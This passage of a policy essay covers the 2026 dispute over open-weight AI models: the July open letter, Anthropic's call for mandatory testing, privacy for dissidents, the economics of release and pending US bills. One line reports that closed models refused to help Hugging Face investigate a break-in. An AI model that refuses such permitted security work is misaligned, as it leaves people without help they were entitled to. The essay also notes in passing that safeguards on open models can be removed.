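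Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before they offer it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The arrangement is voluntary. The order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval to develop or distribute a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

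Letting the American government examine a model before release is most useful when the weights are open, since the government can't ask for changes after people have downloaded them. But the developers of the strongest open-weight models are mostly in China and have little reason to send their models to American security agencies first.

### The argument of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Within days, news organisations reported that some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models, possibly by stopping American companies from using them.

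On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They also defended distillation as a common technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft. Stanford's Alpaca team had used it to turn LLaMA into an assistant.

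Google and OpenAI signed the open letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The early total was 77 firms, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier AI company that declined to sign.

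In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would also do nothing about his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build a stronger model than America's and use it for war or repression, because such a government could keep its model secret.

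Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he says lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. To work, this would have to include China.

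The two sides agreed on more than the public argument suggested. Neither wanted a general ban, and both supported targeted measures against improper distillation. They differ mainly over mandatory tests, especially over what happens when a model fails one. The developer of a closed model can add monitoring or limit who uses it, but a developer that wants to publish weights may not be able to do either, so a failed test could amount to a ban on that release.

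Amodei did not say what should follow a failed test. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

### Power and dependence on suppliers

Supporters of open weights often argue that leaving an important technology to a few companies is dangerous. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* describes closed models as "single points of failure" and says that open weights let customers control their own data, choose a cheaper model for simple work and avoid dependence on one supplier. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses.

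Events in 2026 showed that users of closed models depend on the companies that provide them. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, and the White House clamped down on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* mentions. Willison thought that what happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made it reasonable to fear restrictions on open models too. Customers lose access to a closed model when the company withdraws it, but a business that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep using them.

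Users of open weights still depend on a few companies to train the next model. Seger and colleagues' proposal to give the public a say deals more directly with who makes decisions. But it would require companies to give up some control, and few are likely to do so unless a government makes them.

The abilities a release spreads also matter. Giving more people a good office assistant takes some power from the companies that sell one, but helping more people break into hospital computers gives them power over patients, who have no say in the matter.

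### Privacy for dissidents

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, imagines a woman planning a protest under a hostile government. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her questions, officials can ask the company for her records, and spies or rogue employees can steal them. She avoids these three risks if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer.

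Gladstein has seen activists use AI to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. He also says closed models generally require a bank card, which shuts out billions of people, though several popular chatbots have free versions.

He also admits that running a model locally is still at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone are too weak to serve as the personal assistants that activists want. Someone without a powerful computer would have to use a larger model on another person's server, which brings back some of the danger.

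This is a strong argument for open weights, but most of the work Gladstein describes doesn't require a model without refusals. The main exception is political censorship. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers train some political censorship into them. A Chinese dissident might need a version with those limits removed, but people use the same removal methods to get models to help with fraud.

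The same privacy protects people planning a bombing. A closed service could help activists a little by promising to keep fewer records, but they would have to trust the company and every government with power over it.

### Scrutiny and defence

The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights can make AI safer because many more people can examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. Research on GPT-J and Pythia supports the claim that open weights help people examine models. The claim about safeguards is less convincing because attackers can run a model without them.

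They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei replied that broad access might well help attackers more than defenders, for example in biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Each side argues from the field that best supports its case. Wide access could plausibly do more good than harm in computer security because a software repair can reach users within days, but in biology a vaccine takes far longer. Amodei is right that tests are a better guide than assumptions, but tests of a model measure what it can do for an attacker more easily than how well society can respond.

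Nvidia accepted that people can weaken the safeguards on open models, but wrote that such risks "are not unique to open systems". This is true, but only the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness for all users.

Some people see the ease of removing safeguards as a reason to invest in better open models. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that it doesn't leave the field to China. Anthropic also sees promise in new training methods, including some it has worked on with the research company AE Studio. Better American models would help businesses and careful users most, since an attacker could still choose the least protected model available anywhere.

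### A release that nobody can undo

Both sides accept that publication is permanent. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* calls this a real and distinct risk, and adds that modified versions are difficult to trace. It disagrees with Amodei about how much caution the risk justifies.

A made-up example shows why permanence matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model would cause $5 billion in damage, and that further tests would reveal the danger half the time. If the developer then keeps the model private, the tests prevent an expected:

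0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $50 million

Suppose testing an open-weight model would prevent $50 million in damage, and each month of delay costs users $10 million in lost benefits. Up to five months of testing is then worthwhile. If the developer instead offered the same model through an API, it could prevent 90% of the damage by withdrawing the model at the first sign of trouble. Testing would then prevent only another $5 million in damage, enough to justify about two weeks of delay. So someone can want longer tests for open weights without believing that open models are more dangerous to begin with.

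The calculation holds only if delay keeps the ability away from attackers. If a rival publishes an equally capable model the next month, four more months of private testing prevent very little. National laws have the same problem, because American rules don't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that people anywhere can download. Releasing a closed model isn't completely reversible either. Someone may steal the weights, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo an attack it has already helped with.

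### Where the parties' income comes from

| Organisation | Position in July 2026 | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted and signed the letter | Sells chips to people who train and run models |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Hosts open models |
| Meta | Signed | Publishes one model's weights and sells access to stronger ones |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed later | Sell access to mostly closed models |
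| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposed a ban and wanted mandatory tests | Sells access to closed models |

Axios describes the industry as divided by economic interests. Chip companies gain whenever another model creates demand for hardware, while companies that sell access to a model lose customers if a free one is nearly as good. Nvidia's interest grew in September 2026, when it announced it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026).

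In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that large American AI companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The timing matters to Anthropic because it is preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

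OpenAI and Google are partial exceptions to this pattern, since they sell closed models but still signed. They gave up little by signing, because a company can oppose restrictions on open weights without publishing its own best model. Both had also come under public pressure for not having signed.

These interests don't determine who is right. Outsiders can check some of the claims, as CAISI did when it confirmed the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. Nobody can yet check whether wide access will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Nvidia is confident that it will and Anthropic doubts it, and each position suits the company's business. Gladstein has less to gain financially, though his position reflects the people he works with, who benefit from privacy more than most.

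### China's position

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights but so far has not done so. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". The day before, 29 countries had agreed to set up a new AI organisation in the city, which Lichtenberg describes as a rival to American-led efforts to govern AI.

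Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance security and development. Webster disagrees with observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. The second of the four principles in Xi's speech was about security and keeping AI controllable, and Chinese regulations give security and development equal emphasis.

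Openness has served China well. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed that Chinese companies were closer to the leaders than many people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into products around the world. China's limited supply of chips makes it hard for a company to serve many users while training its next model. If a company publishes its weights, others can run the model on their own hardware. Cheap models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

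Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware, and the government already watches the platforms activists would have to use to reach the public. This complicates Gladstein's hopes, because a private model helps an activist prepare a protest in secret but doesn't provide a safe way to tell people about it.

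Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change the policy. When he wrote this in mid-August, American and British testers had judged recent Chinese models to be well behind the best at hacking. Two weeks later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is much stronger at hacking, and Beijing evidently tolerated that as well. Attackers can use such a model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones, so China has its own reasons to consider the kind of joint testing that Amodei proposed.

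### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, three major bills on advanced AI were pending in the US Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows how such a law could apply to open weights without a special rule for them. It defines deploying a model to include making it available to others "for use, modification, copying", which closely describes publishing weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a company offers a model that requires a new risk assessment. A company that first sold access to a model and later published the weights, as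 Meta did with its Spark models, might therefore have to assess the model twice.

The bill would leave out most small developers. To fall under the duty to publish a safety plan, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters was well below that. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining alone would take it over the limit only after:

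10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 400 trillion tokens

That is about 25 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. The bill also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can be a lot, but a capable open-weight model could still fall below the limit. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to this bill.

The FRONTIER Act also includes a version of marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could defend a release by pointing to a textbook but not to another company's model, so developers could not use one release to justify the next. Another clause weakens the rule somewhat, because it covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public.

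Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. This suggests that the practice now differs greatly from the voluntary order of June.

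The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor as well as two Democratic ones. They announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which does not mention open weights. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately after the law passed, while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

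For open weights, the power to block a release matters far more than the power to halt a model afterwards, because an emergency order would not remove copies already downloaded. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. For an open-weight model, a court would have to decide whether the original developer or the person who fine-tuned it was responsible, which was a major point of dispute over SB 1047.

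An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is more explicit. It defines deploying an advanced system to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so its federal testing programme would apply to open releases as well as closed ones. The bill's sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta about LLaMA in 2023.

Other proposals would help American open models compete. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that in September Congress advanced a bill to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), published in October by a conservative think tank, proposed legal protection for developers who publish weights. Such protection could encourage more American releases, but unless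 developers had to test their models to qualify, it would remove one of the few reasons they have to worry about modified copies.

On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it said lowered costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The same week, the White House's SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
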